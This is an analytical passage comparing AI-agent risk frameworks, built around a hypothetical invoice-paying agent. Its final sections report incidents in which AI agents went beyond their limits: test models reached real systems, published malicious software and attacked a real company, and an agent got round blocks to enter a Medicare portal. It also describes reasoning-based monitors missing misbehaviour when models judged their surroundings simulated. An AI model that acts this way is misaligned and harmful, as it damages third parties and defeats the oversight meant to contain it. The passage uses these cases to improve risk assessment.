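Removing the average from the rule wouldn't change any agent's tier, although Liu and colleagues say they kept it to distinguish low risk from medium. If every rating is 1, the average is also 1, so requiring it to be below 1.5 adds nothing. The average can reach 1.5 only if at least one rating is 2 or 3, and that rating already makes the agent medium or high risk.

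This leaves only one low-risk combination out of the 531,441 that twelve axes with three levels each allow. Another 4,095 are medium and the remaining 527,345 are high. Real agents don't spread evenly over these combinations, but none of the seven worked examples is rated low either. The knowledge assistant only answers questions from documents, yet it isn't rated low because it remembers the current session and may see internal files, as nearly every useful assistant in a company does.

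The top tier can include harmless agents too. ARC gives a 3 for any long-term memory that persists between sessions. A spelling assistant that remembered whether each colleague preferred British or American English would therefore be high risk and need validation by an outside party. The invoice agent's notes on suppliers would put it in the same tier even if it couldn't pay out money.

Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that their rule is too restrictive and might discourage useful products. Their example is software that listens to consultations in Britain's National Health Service. It has risky features but saves clinicians a lot of time. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that flagging high-risk properties early gives developers time to build guardrails.

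The reply is convincing for properties like irreversibility. If an agent can permanently delete a company's records, having no memory shouldn't lower its tier. But the argument holds only if the top level of every axis is dangerous enough to justify the strictest safeguards, and long-term memory isn't. ARC could keep its rule and require more for a 3 on persistence, such as memory that can change what the agent pays, sends or deletes. Every axis in a highest-rating rule needs this kind of check, and with twelve axes there are more chances to set a threshold too low.

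### AIVSS starts from CVSS

AIVSS begins with a flaw's CVSS score, a number from 0 to 10. To get that score, an assessor records facts such as whether an attacker can reach the system over the internet, whether they need an account, and how much damage they could do.

FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, explains in its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) how the current version turns those facts into a number. The developers sorted about 15 million possible combinations into 270 groups. Experts compared combinations representing each group, and the developers used their answers to rank the groups by severity. The score therefore depends on people's judgements about whole combinations. FIRST stresses that the score measures severity, not risk. It doesn't measure how likely an attack is or what the affected system is worth to a company.

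The previous version's equation looked arbitrary, but a test supported it. NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation*, a draft study by the US standards institute, compared the equation's scores with those of scoring systems that fully agreed with the experts who maintain CVSS. The scores differed by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. The best defence of arithmetic on ratings is probably that a formula with no theoretical basis can still be useful if it reproduces what experts would have decided case by case, and a publisher can check whether it does.

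OWASP then adds an "uplift" for the agent around the flaw:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor total is the sum of the scores for ten properties of the agent, such as autonomy and persistence. Each property scores 0 if absent, 0.5 if partial and 1 if full. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if no exploit is known. OWASP uses 0.97 by default because many attacks on agents are written in plain language, and other AI systems can quickly turn a published description into a working attack.

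In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal over a long conversation. The flaw's CVSS score is only 2.1, which is 7.9 below the maximum. The factor total is 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. Adding the uplift to the CVSS score gives 7.1 without mitigation, which is high. Scores from 4.0 count as medium, from 7.0 as high and from 9.0 as critical.

| OWASP's example | CVSS score | AIVSS score |
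|---|---|---|
| Orchestration of other agents | 9.4 (critical) | 10.0 (critical) |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 (critical) | 9.9 (critical) |
| Supply chain | 9.3 (critical) | 9.7 (critical) |
| Access control | 8.7 (high) | 9.7 (critical) |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 (high) | 9.3 (critical) |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 (high) | 9.4 (critical) |
| Critical systems | 6.9 (medium) | 9.2 (critical) |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 (medium) | 8.9 (high) |
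| Untraceability | 5.3 (medium) | 8.3 (high) |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 (low) | 7.1 (high) |

Before the uplift, the examples score between 2.1 and 9.4, with three rated critical, three high, three medium and one low. After it, they score between 7.1 and 10.0, with seven rated critical and three high.

The compression follows from the formula. Before mitigation, the AIVSS score is a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10. The weight on the 10 grows with the factor total and is between 63% and 92% in these examples. Even a trivial flaw in an agent with a factor total of 6.5 will therefore score above 6.

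OWASP advises that when the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, the agent's freedom is the main problem, and the company should restrict the agent's tools or memory before patching the flaw. That is good advice, but a team with seven critical findings out of ten still has to decide where to start. The formula also ranks flaws with the same factor ratings and multipliers in the same order as CVSS does, so it is more useful for comparing flaws in different agents.

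For the invoice agent, an assessor might give full points for autonomy, natural-language control and persistence, half points for tools, context, non-determinism and opacity, and nothing for the other three, for a total of 5. If its email filter had a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0, the AIVSS score would be 6.0 + 4.0 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 7.9. Removing the agent's memory would lower this only to 7.6. Showing that the company has partial mitigations, which multiply the score by 0.83, would lower it from 7.9 to 6.6 and move the flaw from high to medium, so a team under pressure to reduce its scores will probably spend its time arguing about mitigations.

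### What strong mitigation does to an AIVSS score

Strong mitigation multiplies the score by 0.67. The maximum score before mitigation is 10, so a finding with strong mitigation can score at most 6.7 and can't rate above medium risk. The multiplier gives OWASP's ten examples scores from 4.7 to 6.7, all medium. OWASP tells companies to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so the flaw that began at 2.1 would have the same priority as the two that began at 9.4.

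OWASP assumes no mitigation by default because safeguards around agents are often incomplete, easy to bypass or untested. To count as strong, safeguards must work under realistic conditions and, where applicable, block the action if they fail. OWASP limits the reduction to a third because agents can behave in ways that no safeguard fully anticipates. It calls the 0.67 figure provisional and wants to adjust it once companies report how well their mitigations work.

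Still, that reasoning does not justify applying the mitigation factor to the whole score. OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor to which the agent's properties add risk, but the factor can reduce the total below that floor. Tool misuse has a CVSS score of 9.4, which the agent's properties raise to 9.9 and strong mitigation then lowers to 6.6. Applying the factor only to the added risk would keep the floor, but the score would then not reflect safeguards against the underlying flaw.

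OWASP also warns companies not to average scores across findings, because AIVSS scores are ordinal. The step from 5 to 6 doesn't represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10, so the average of a 5 and a 9 has no clear meaning. An average could also hide an urgent finding.

The warning is correct, but it also applies to OWASP's formula, which adds up ten ordinal ratings and multiplies the total by a gap between CVSS scores before anyone has a score to average. The value assigned to "partial" can decide a severity band. If it were 0.3 instead of 0.5, goal manipulation would score 6.9 and be medium instead of high. OWASP's advice to ignore differences within a band reduces the false precision but makes the borders matter more. Memory manipulation at 8.9 and critical systems at 9.2 are in different bands, although 9.2 and 10.0 count as equal.

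### Looking up the tier in a table

A company can avoid the arithmetic by listing the tier for each combination of ratings. CERT/CC does this for its three questions about agents. Its *CVSS v4* does the same for CVSS, using a series of tables to turn facts about a flaw into a severity label without calculating a numerical score. OWASP's team is developing decision trees to use alongside AIVSS.

With a table, the company can put the payroll agent above the scheduling assistant simply because it thinks that is right. The table may still contain bad judgements, but they are visible, so anyone who disagrees can point to the row and argue about it. That is much easier than arguing about whether to add or multiply the ratings.

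A table also limits the number of axes. Three axes with three levels each need 27 rows, which a few people could fill in during an afternoon. Four axes need 81 rows, seven need 2,187, and twelve need more than half a million. FIRST's 270 groups show that experts can manage far more combinations by grouping them beforehand, but few companies could organise an exercise on that scale for their own agents.

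The invoice agent's company could combine the highest-rating rule with a short table. It would choose one or two conditions that put an agent in the top tier whatever its other ratings, such as a worst-day loss above the 50,000 euros the company can bear. All other agents would get their tier from a 27-row table for autonomy, privilege and persistence. With one check a day, the invoice agent could lose 160,000 euros, so it would go in the top tier. The spelling assistant would get its tier from the table, where the company could treat long-term memory as harmless in an agent that can't pay, send or delete anything.

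## Comparing ratings from different frameworks

The invoice agent's company has its own rule for assigning tiers, but its vendors, customers and auditors may use others. Suppose the company buys a second agent, which reimburses travel expenses, and the vendor supplies an ARC assessment that puts the agent in Tier 2, medium risk. The company could simply enter "medium" in its own register if it had a reliable crosswalk, a table that matches one framework's categories to another's.

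### When a conversion table can't work

A crosswalk has to match each rating in the first framework to a single tier in the second. If the first framework rates two agents alike and the second puts them in different tiers, both agents share a row in the table, and the tier in that row will be wrong for at least one of them. Better wording or more experienced assessors won't help, because the first framework's ratings don't include the fact that separates the two agents.

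Two hypothetical versions of the invoice agent differ only in speed, because the payment service lets one make 10 payments an hour and the other 40. The company's rule puts an agent in the top tier if the possible loss on the worst ordinary day is more than 50,000 euros. The company rates all other agents with a table, which in this example would put the invoice agent in the middle tier.

| | 10 payments an hour | 40 payments an hour |
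|---|---|---|
| ARC's twelve ratings | Identical | Identical |
| ARC tier | 3 | 3 |
| Worst ordinary day | 40,000 euros lost | 160,000 euros lost |
| The company's tier | Middle | Top |

No table can convert ARC ratings into the company's tiers, even if it uses all twelve ratings. Converting in the other direction doesn't work either. The company doesn't rate the routes by which data can leave, so it could give two agents the same ratings when only one of them can email outsiders. ARC might put that agent in Tier 3 and the other in Tier 2.

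ARC's own examples show the same problem. Liu and colleagues match the five autonomy levels of Feng and colleagues to their own tiers, with Levels 1 and 2 as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 as high. But their tool-using agent is in Tier 3 and their transaction agent is in Tier 2, though both are at Level 3. Their decision support system is only at Level 1 or 2, but it is in Tier 3 because it handles regulated data. ARC should work this way, since autonomy is only one of the properties that determine the tier. However, it means that a system's tier can't be worked out from its autonomy level alone, except at Level 5, which always leads to Tier 3.

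A rating from another framework can still rule out some properties of an agent. If the vendor of the expenses agent applied ARC correctly, Tier 2 means none of the twelve ratings is a 3, so the agent has no long-term memory and doesn't handle regulated data. It also can't have full authority to make payments, which is odd for an agent that reimburses people. Liu and colleagues rated their own payment agent too low on this axis, and the vendor may have followed their example. The company should ask for the twelve ratings and the facts behind them, starting with how much the agent can pay out in a day.

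### What each rating describes

Two frameworks with identical axes could still be hard to compare if they rated different things. ARC assigns one tier to each agent, while AIVSS scores each security flaw separately. An agent with six known flaws therefore has six AIVSS scores. An agent with no known flaws has no score, possibly just because nobody has looked for flaws in it.

A CBRA score describes an AI service as one company uses it. The invoice agent scores 24, partly because staff could pay invoices by hand if the agent stopped working. If nobody at the company knew how to do that any more, and suppliers stopped delivering when they weren't paid, its criticality could rise from 2 to 3 and its score to 36 without any change to the software. A vendor therefore can't supply one CBRA score that is right for every customer, only some of the facts that go into each customer's score.

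The result can also depend on where the assessor draws the boundary of the system. Liu and colleagues give a group of agents the highest tier of any agent in it. If the expenses agent began passing claims to the invoice agent, the two together would be in Tier 3, but an assessor who rated the expenses agent alone would still put it in Tier 2.

Frameworks from the same publisher can differ in how they account for safeguards. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes both CBRA and RiskRubric. CBRA starts from the worst that could happen, although some safeguards lower its ratings. RiskRubric measures residual risk by attacking a system and recording how often the attacks succeed. A powerful agent that resisted nearly every attack could be high risk under CBRA and low risk under RiskRubric, so customers need to know which method produced a rating.

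Singapore's framework supports another decision, whether to use an agent for a task at all. LatticeFlow (2026), which turned the framework into a list of risks and controls, summarises this step as weighing likelihood and impact against benefit. Neither ARC nor CBRA includes benefit in its rating. An agent that saved a hospital thousands of hours might therefore, without contradiction, be worth using under Singapore's approach and still be in the top tier under ARC.

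Ratings are also hard to compare because frameworks use the same terms differently. In CBRA, "impact" means the most harm that one bad event could plausibly do, including harm from poor decisions made at scale, such as mispricing. In CVSS, it means damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems. Two frameworks share the name ARC, so "assessed under ARC" could refer to either.

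### The EU AI Act classifies uses

The EU AI Act bases most of its categories on what a system is for. It bans a short list of practices and treats a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs an outside safety check under certain EU laws. The second is when its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as filtering job applications, judging people's creditworthiness or deciding who gets public benefits. The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

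Paying a company's suppliers isn't on the list, so the invoice agent is probably not high-risk under the Act. Raising its approval limit from 5,000 euros to 5 million wouldn't change that. But if the company also used the agent to judge the creditworthiness of self-employed suppliers, the agent could become high-risk even if its permissions stayed the same.

What a system does still matters somewhat. The Act exempts some systems with a listed purpose if they don't materially influence decisions, for instance because they only do a narrow procedural task. The exemption never covers systems that profile people.

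The Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that act with some autonomy and affect their surroundings, which covers most agents. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the Act's scope leaves out agents because it was written before they were common. However, the Act doesn't use privilege, speed or memory to decide which agents are high-risk.

The intended purpose of a general-purpose agent is harder to establish. A vendor might sell a web-browsing agent for office work, and a manager might then ask it to rank job applicants. Under the EU AI Act, an organisation that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. Such a change usually required a project and a budget with older software, but a manager can now make it with a one-sentence instruction that the company's legal department may never see.

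Under the Act's original timetable, the rules for listed high-risk uses were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so a company has to check which date now applies to its system.

The Cloud Security Alliance describes CBRA's tiers as similar in spirit to the Act's. For four of the Alliance's examples, the next table compares CBRA's tiers with the Act's categories and the tiers an ARC assessor would probably choose.

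| System | CBRA | ARC | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts marketing text | Low | Medium, if it remembers the session | Not high-risk |
| Answers customers and issues refunds | Medium | High, because the public uses it | Not high-risk, but customers must know it is AI |
| Negotiates with suppliers and reorders stock | Medium | High, because it places orders itself | Not high-risk |
| Screens job applicants' CVs | Medium | High, if their data count as regulated | High-risk |

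CBRA puts the stock agent and the CV screener in the same tier, but the Act treats only the CV screener as high-risk, so no table can convert CBRA tiers into the Act's categories. The Cloud Security Alliance is also inconsistent about the screener. It gives a CV screener as an example of medium risk, but then lists employment decisions among the EU's high-risk uses and says CBRA flags such uses as high risk too.

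### The five-country guidance lists dangers

On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced joint guidance on agents from security agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), sorts the risks into five categories. The last column adds a hypothetical case for the invoice agent.

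| Category | What it covers | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Too much access, stolen or faked identities | It can change suppliers' bank details but only needs to read them |
| Design and configuration | Unvetted components, permissions that the system checks only once | It can still pay after staff withdraw its permission, because the system checked only at start-up |
| Behaviour | Unintended shortcuts, deception, manipulation by attackers | Told to clear a backlog, it stops matching invoices to orders |
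| Structural | Failures and attacks that spread through connected agents and tools | Its wrong entries distort another agent's cash forecast |
| Accountability | Actions that people can't trace or explain | The log shows a payment but not the reason for it |

The agencies' risk categories are kinds of danger rather than axes. They have no levels, and it would be hard to add any. Structural risks, for example, include malicious tools with trusted-sounding names, requests that use up a system's computing capacity, and intercepted messages between agents. One agent might be safe from malicious tools but easy to overload, while another is the reverse, and the category gives an assessor no way to decide which is worse.

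A single incident can also belong to several categories. The agencies describe a procurement agent with broad access to a company's financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The agencies present this as a privilege risk, because the agent has far more access than it should. But the company checked the agent's permissions only at launch, which is a configuration problem. Other agents trust its output, which is a structural problem, and the logs look normal, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. An assessor who turned the categories into axes could count the same weakness four times.

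One recommendation in the guidance resembles a classification. The agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards accordingly, but they don't define levels for these properties. Following this advice, the company could treat a 50-euro payment to a regular supplier differently from a 5,000-euro payment to a new account, even though the same agent makes both.

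The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but "low" means different things in different frameworks. The Cloud Security Alliance counts an agent that sorts an inbox and drafts replies as low risk if a company keeps it in a closed environment. The same agent would be at least medium risk under ARC because it sees confidential email. A company that used ARC's tiers to follow the agencies' advice would have to switch off nearly every useful agent it had, which the agencies surely did not intend.

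### The invoice agent under nine schemes

| Scheme | What it classifies | Result for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | An agent | Tier 3, because its notes last between sessions |
| CBRA | An AI service at one company | A score of 24, with 16 to 54 defensible, and no official tier |
| Singapore's framework | A use of an agent | Ten factors to weigh, and no tier |
| AIVSS | A security flaw | Nothing until someone names a flaw |
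| Feng and colleagues | The role left to the user | Level 4, approver |
| Zeltser | Each kind of action | L4 for reading, L3 for spending |
| EU AI Act | An intended use | Probably not high-risk |
| Five-country guidance | Kinds of danger, and single actions | No rating |
| The company's own rule | An agent with a standard daily check | Top tier |

Several of these ratings seem to conflict because the frameworks assess different risks. The Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights, while an agent that sends the company's money to a thief mainly hurts the company. So it can be correct to put the invoice agent outside the Act's high-risk category and in the company's top tier.

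Cut-offs borrowed from elsewhere can give the same CBRA score different ratings. *Attack Surface and Capability Metrics*, an online overview of risk measures, rates CBRA scores up to 6 as low, 7 to 24 as medium and 25 or more as high. That makes the invoice agent only just a medium risk. If an assessor raises its criticality by one level, its score becomes 36, which is high by the overview's cut-offs but medium by those of the vendor Gamut. The overview's cut-offs also don't fit the Alliance's scores, because they are meant for axes that run from 1 to 4, while the Alliance prints a scale from 1 to 3.

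Several of Singapore's ten factors point towards more risk, because the agent keeps bank details between sessions, reads email from strangers and makes payments that people can only partly reverse. Others point towards less, because the task is simple, the company built the agent itself and no other agents are involved. IMDA names the scope of actions, reversibility and autonomy as the main examples of what determines the risk, but it leaves the organisation to decide how to weigh the factors. A table could turn these findings into a tier only if someone first decided, for example, how far a simple task offsets the risk of storing bank details.

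AIVSS needs the most additional information. The hypothetical flaw in the agent's email filter scored 7.9, but a different flaw in the same agent could score much lower. The company could record the highest score among the agent's known flaws, but the agent would then appear safer if staff stopped looking for flaws.

### What crosswalks keep and lose

Most published crosswalks match risks to safeguards rather than converting ratings. OWASP released version 0.8 of its scoring system, AIVSS, with a crosswalk to AIUC-1, a standard for the security, safety and reliability of agents. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that AIUC-1 assesses specific deployments, and the newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that it has more than 50 requirements.

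An AIVSS score measures how severe a flaw is, while a deployment either meets a requirement or doesn't. Matching flaws to requirements can help the company find the requirements that concern its email filter without reading through all 50 for each flaw. But the match can't turn a score of 7.9 into a pass or a fail, because the company would find the same requirements if the score were 4.

Crosswalks can also reveal gaps. A second crosswalk, OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), matches the AIUC-1 standard to OWASP's Top 10 list of risks for agentic applications. It identifies eight areas where the standard may need new or broader requirements, including agents' identities and ways to contain an agent while it runs. A company that relies on AIUC-1 could check these areas itself. The list of gaps may be more valuable than the matches, since a long table of matches can make it seem that everything has an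 equivalent.

Matching categories between frameworks often loses distinctions. AIVSS has separate entries for access control violations and identity impersonation, while the Top 10 combines identity and privilege abuse in one. OWASP scores its example of an access control violation at 9.7 and its example of identity impersonation at 9.3. Once either AIVSS entry is converted to the Top 10 category, a reader can't tell which problem it described, and converting it back means choosing between the two. OWASP publishes both lists, so this can happen even within one organisation.

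LatticeFlow's version of the Singapore framework, with 18 risks and 94 controls, shows a similar loss. It reduces the factors for judging a use to a single control, which is to assess the use before developing or deploying the agent. A company matching another framework to this list control by control could tick that control after a short conversation, although IMDA lists ten factors to consider.

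The Cloud Security Alliance says CBRA's three tiers map directly to its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of about 240 controls, but it doesn't list which controls belong to which tier. It says that a low-risk system needs a core set, a medium-risk system most of the controls, and a high-risk system all the relevant ones. In one illustration, a company applies 150 controls to a medium-risk system. Two companies with the same medium-risk agent could therefore choose quite different sets. The Alliance compares its approach to FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, but FedRAMP has a defined set of controls for each level.

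This mapping preserves the order of the tiers, since a higher tier means more controls, but not the reason an agent is in its tier. An agent with CBRA ratings of 3 for criticality, 1 for autonomy, 3 for permissions and 2 for impact scores 18, and so does an agent rated 1, 3, 2 and 3. The first has powerful permissions but does nothing without approval, so the company should probably concentrate on its credentials and on whether the approvers read what they approve. The second works alone and can do widespread damage, so it needs monitoring and a quick way to stop it. If the company chooses controls by tier, both agents get the same ones. If it keeps the four ratings, as the Alliance advises, it can choose controls for each axis instead.

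Joining several crosswalks makes errors more likely. The Alliance also maps its matrix to other standards, including NIST's profile for generative AI, so a company could map a CBRA tier to the matrix and then to the NIST profile. If each match were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, a chain of three matches would be right 73% of the time.

Crosswalks are also hard to maintain. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) covers 51 vulnerabilities and 25 frameworks, which makes 1,275 combinations. When one framework changes, someone has to recheck up to 51 combinations. The project is open source, so volunteers can share the work, but they also have to notice that a framework has changed.

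### One standard or one record of facts

If everyone used the same standard, there would be no need to compare ratings across frameworks. The Cloud Security Alliance's proposal for a single autonomy scale points out that "AI agent" can mean a chatbot that suggests replies or a system that changes live software by itself. It argues that without a shared vocabulary, companies struggle to choose controls or to explain their agents to boards, regulators and insurers. Companies that have to fill in four questionnaires about the same agent probably share Resilient Cyber's complaint about "framework sprawl".

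A shared standard would also make it possible to learn from losses. If a thousand companies rated their agents on the same scale, an insurer could check whether agents in the top tier caused more damage. If every company used its own scale, each could learn only from its own few incidents. This is the best argument for a single standard, and it applies even if the standard isn't especially good at first.

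NIST would be an obvious organisation to write a scale for rating agents. According to *AI Security Standards in Q1 2026*, a review of that quarter, the US government launched a programme on standards for agents on 17 February 2026. The review also lists a NIST outline for COSAiS, a project to adapt NIST's security controls to AI systems. But a set of controls is not a rating scale, and NIST's general framework for AI risk was still at version 1.0, with no draft of a second version.

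People would still use a single standard for different decisions. A regulator asks what a system is for, a security team asks which flaw to fix first, and the invoice agent's company asks how much money it could lose by evening. A standard that served all of them would need many axes, and most users would have to fill in ratings they didn't need. CVSS works as a shared standard largely because its users all rate the same kind of thing, a software flaw.

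The five countries' agencies want organisations to handle agent security within the cybersecurity frameworks they already use, and they describe standards for agents as immature. A company that adopted one of today's scales as its only standard might soon have to replace it.

Another approach is to keep separate frameworks but record the facts about each agent once, so that each framework's assessor can work from the same record. The next table shows how this might look for the invoice agent.

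| Fact in the record | Where assessors would use it |
|---|---|
| Pays up to 5,000 euros without approval | Autonomy in ARC, CBRA and AIVSS |
| Keeps notes on suppliers between sessions | Persistence in ARC and AIVSS, autonomy in CBRA, sensitive data in Singapore's framework |
| Makes 40 payments an hour, which staff check once a day | The company's loss estimate |
| Staff recover about half of any wrong payment | Reversibility in ARC and Singapore's framework, impact in CBRA |
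| Staff could pay invoices by hand | Criticality in CBRA |
| The company built the agent | Outside provider in Singapore's framework |
| Its purpose is to pay suppliers | The EU AI Act |

The record avoids the problem with the two versions of the agent because it includes the payment rate, which ARC leaves out. It also needs less upkeep than crosswalks. Linking every pair of 25 frameworks would take 300 crosswalks, while the record needs only 25 sets of instructions for turning the facts into a rating, one for each framework.

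Parts of such a record already exist. Liu and colleagues collect an agent's name, type, ID, industry and region before rating it. OWASP has published a machine-readable format for AIVSS reports, in which the final score is the main result and the ratings behind it are optional. A company that receives an AIVSS score from a vendor should also ask for those ratings.

If a record has 20 facts and each takes a minute to find, 300 agents would take 100 hours. That is a substantial job, but less work than gathering the same facts separately for four frameworks. A new framework may also require a fact that nobody recorded. Some entries will still need judgement, such as whether staff could really pay invoices by hand after two years without practice. The company would also have to restrict who can read the record, because an attacker could use its list of every agent's permissions and the times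 when nobody is watching.

For now, separate frameworks with a shared record seem the better choice, with common definitions for the few words that everyone uses, such as autonomy. Common definitions and a common format for the facts would also give insurers much of the data that a single standard would. The company can then ask the vendor of the expenses agent for the same facts it records about its own agents, and apply its own rule to them. If the vendor won't disclose the daily payment limit, the company gives the agent the top level for privilege, as it would for one of its own agents.

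## Revising the classification after changes and incidents

A record of facts describes an agent as it was on the day someone filled it in. Six months later, the invoice agent may be able to email suppliers, because someone in accounts wanted it to chase missing order numbers. Its approval limit may have risen from 5,000 to 10,000 euros, its notes may now include bank details, and it may run on a newer model, but the register still shows the old ratings and tier.

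With email, the agent could send bank details to a stranger. The higher limit doubles what it can pay out in a day without approval, from 1.6 to 3.2 million euros. With bank details in its memory, one false note can misdirect a supplier's payments for weeks. The new model is the hardest change to assess because the agent's tools and permissions stay the same, but it may get better at its job or at getting around obstacles.

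Teams rarely think of these changes as launching a new agent. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, observe that teams bury decisions about an agent's authority in prompts, tool definitions and runtime settings. Whoever edits the prompt may not know that the company has a classification.

A yearly review catches such changes late. If one agent in 20 changes each month, about 46% of agents will have changed at least once by the end of the year. A company with 300 agents would then have about 138 ratings that may be out of date.

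### Tracking an agent as it changes

*Towards Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) proposes measuring AI systems continuously on three dimensions. Decision authority is whether the person or the system actually decides. Process autonomy is how far the system runs without human intervention. Accountability is how responsibility is divided, including whether people can trace and correct a decision. An organisation sets thresholds on these dimensions, changes its oversight when a system crosses one, and adjusts the thresholds as evidence comes in. The paper compares this to lending, where banks continually score borrowers and adjust the cut-off as the economy changes.

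They would keep risk tiers, such as those in the EU AI Act, as a baseline and track systems within them. They give four example thresholds, and the last column adds the invoice agent.

| Threshold | What has changed | Suggested response | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification to delegation | People can no longer check every output | Audit samples, handle exceptions better | Payments rise from 40 to 400 an hour |
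| Process to outcome | Seeing how the system works is no longer enough | Check the results | A new model matches invoices to orders in ways the logs don't explain |
| Information to authority | The system decides instead of advising | Make overriding easier, formalise responsibility | Approvers agree to every large payment unread |
| Individual to collective | Systems' joint behaviour matters more than any one system's | Monitor the whole network | The expenses agent starts passing claims to it |

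An agent can cross the third of these thresholds without any change to its settings. Engin and Hand cite credit-scoring tools that officially only supported decisions but came to make them in practice, as reviewers increasingly deferred to their output. To detect this shift in a hospital, they suggest tracking how often clinicians override a diagnostic system.

The invoice agent's company could track how often approvers reject a large payment, but the figure would be noisy. Suppose approvers see 50 large payments a month and 2% of them are wrong. Even approvers who caught every error would reject nothing in 36% of months. They would go three months in a row without a rejection only about 5% of the time, so such a run would suggest that approvers were missing errors, but the agent might also have improved. Planting a false invoice would help the company tell which had happened.

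Engin and Hand anticipate the objection from Khoo and colleagues that the quantities and thresholds are hard to determine. They point out that GDP and inflation are also built from many components, and governments base large decisions on them. A measure of autonomy could similarly combine the share of decisions made without approval, the range of actions the agent may take and its capacity to modify itself. They accept that validated measures still need a lot of research.

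The reply shows that measurement is possible in principle, but it gives no number. Combining components into one score also brings back the problem of weighting them. Lenders can calibrate a cut-off because they see thousands of loans default, but the invoice agent's company may have had no serious losses. For now, the company would do better to track facts such as the daily payment total and the date of the last check, and set thresholds on those.

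### A security test with an open connection

Three incidents from 2026 provide a rough test of the axes. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access and asked them to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. But a misconfiguration in the tests, which an outside partner had built, left the internet connection open. One model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Another attacked a real company with a similar name to the fictional target.

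An assessor would probably have rated the tests as harmless. Anthropic acknowledges in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) that a range with only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk". Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about the open connection, so any form would have recorded that there was none.

The agent's tier would have depended on the combining rule. ARC would have put it in the top tier for autonomy alone, because it worked for 10 to 34 hours without real-time oversight. That tier is right, but a rating based on autonomy wouldn't have led anyone to check the connection. Under CBRA, the agent might have scored 3 for autonomy and 1 on everything else, for a product of 3. Correcting permissions and impact to 3 raises the product to 27, and moves the agent from low to medium risk by the vendor Gamut's cut-offs.

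The simplest explanation is that an existing axis was given the wrong value. Privilege describes an agent's permitted reach, which is what people have decided it may use. The blast radius rating should be based on the agent's actual reach, which is everything it can get to in practice, whether through a mistake, a forgotten credential or a block that doesn't hold. In these tests, the permitted reach was a few fictional machines, but the actual reach was the internet.

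The invoice agent has a similar gap, because the company permits it to pay suppliers but the payment service will send money to any bank account. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) focuses on governing the authority an agent holds when it acts, which can differ from what the company approved at launch. To find out what the agent can actually do, someone has to try actions from inside its environment, such as opening an outside website or paying one cent to an unlisted account.

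There is also a case for adding an axis that measures how readily a model oversteps its task, because models differ in this. In a simulated replica of the software-package incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible for the original, took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. The closest equivalent in the seven frameworks compared earlier is the safety evidence in Toh and Jain's fourth axis.

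Such an axis would be hard to rate before launch. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal misbehaviour this severe. In the replica, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody knows how they would act on real systems. Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour, which may eventually support a rating. But it believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, which is a good reason to correct the reach rating first.

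In Anthropic's later tests, its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour. Other new monitors, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the software-package incident because they classified everything as simulated on the basis of that reasoning. An assessor who recorded only that the agent was monitored could therefore have badly misjudged the control axis.

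### A research agent in a Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models, and its task was to research medical spending. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body.

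The portal held aggregated figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the agent viewed non-public statistics and internal file names. It also created a small test file on the server. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes the prime minister as saying the agent ran into blocks and found a way around them.

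Before the breach, an assessor could have described this agent as one that looks up public statistics. ARC's levels would then suggest low data sensitivity, and a 1 for action authority because the task only involves reading. But a connection that can send requests to a website can also change things on a badly protected server. Singapore's factor for access to external systems would at least have drawn the assessor's attention to the connection, although IMDA had other dangers in mind, such as leaked data and prompt injection.

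This value was also wrong, but OpenAI could not have corrected it by examining the agent more closely, because the agent's actual reach depended on a flaw in a government server. When an agent has open web access, the company should therefore treat the agent's actual reach as unknown and rate it at the top level, as it does when it can't find out an agent's payment limit.

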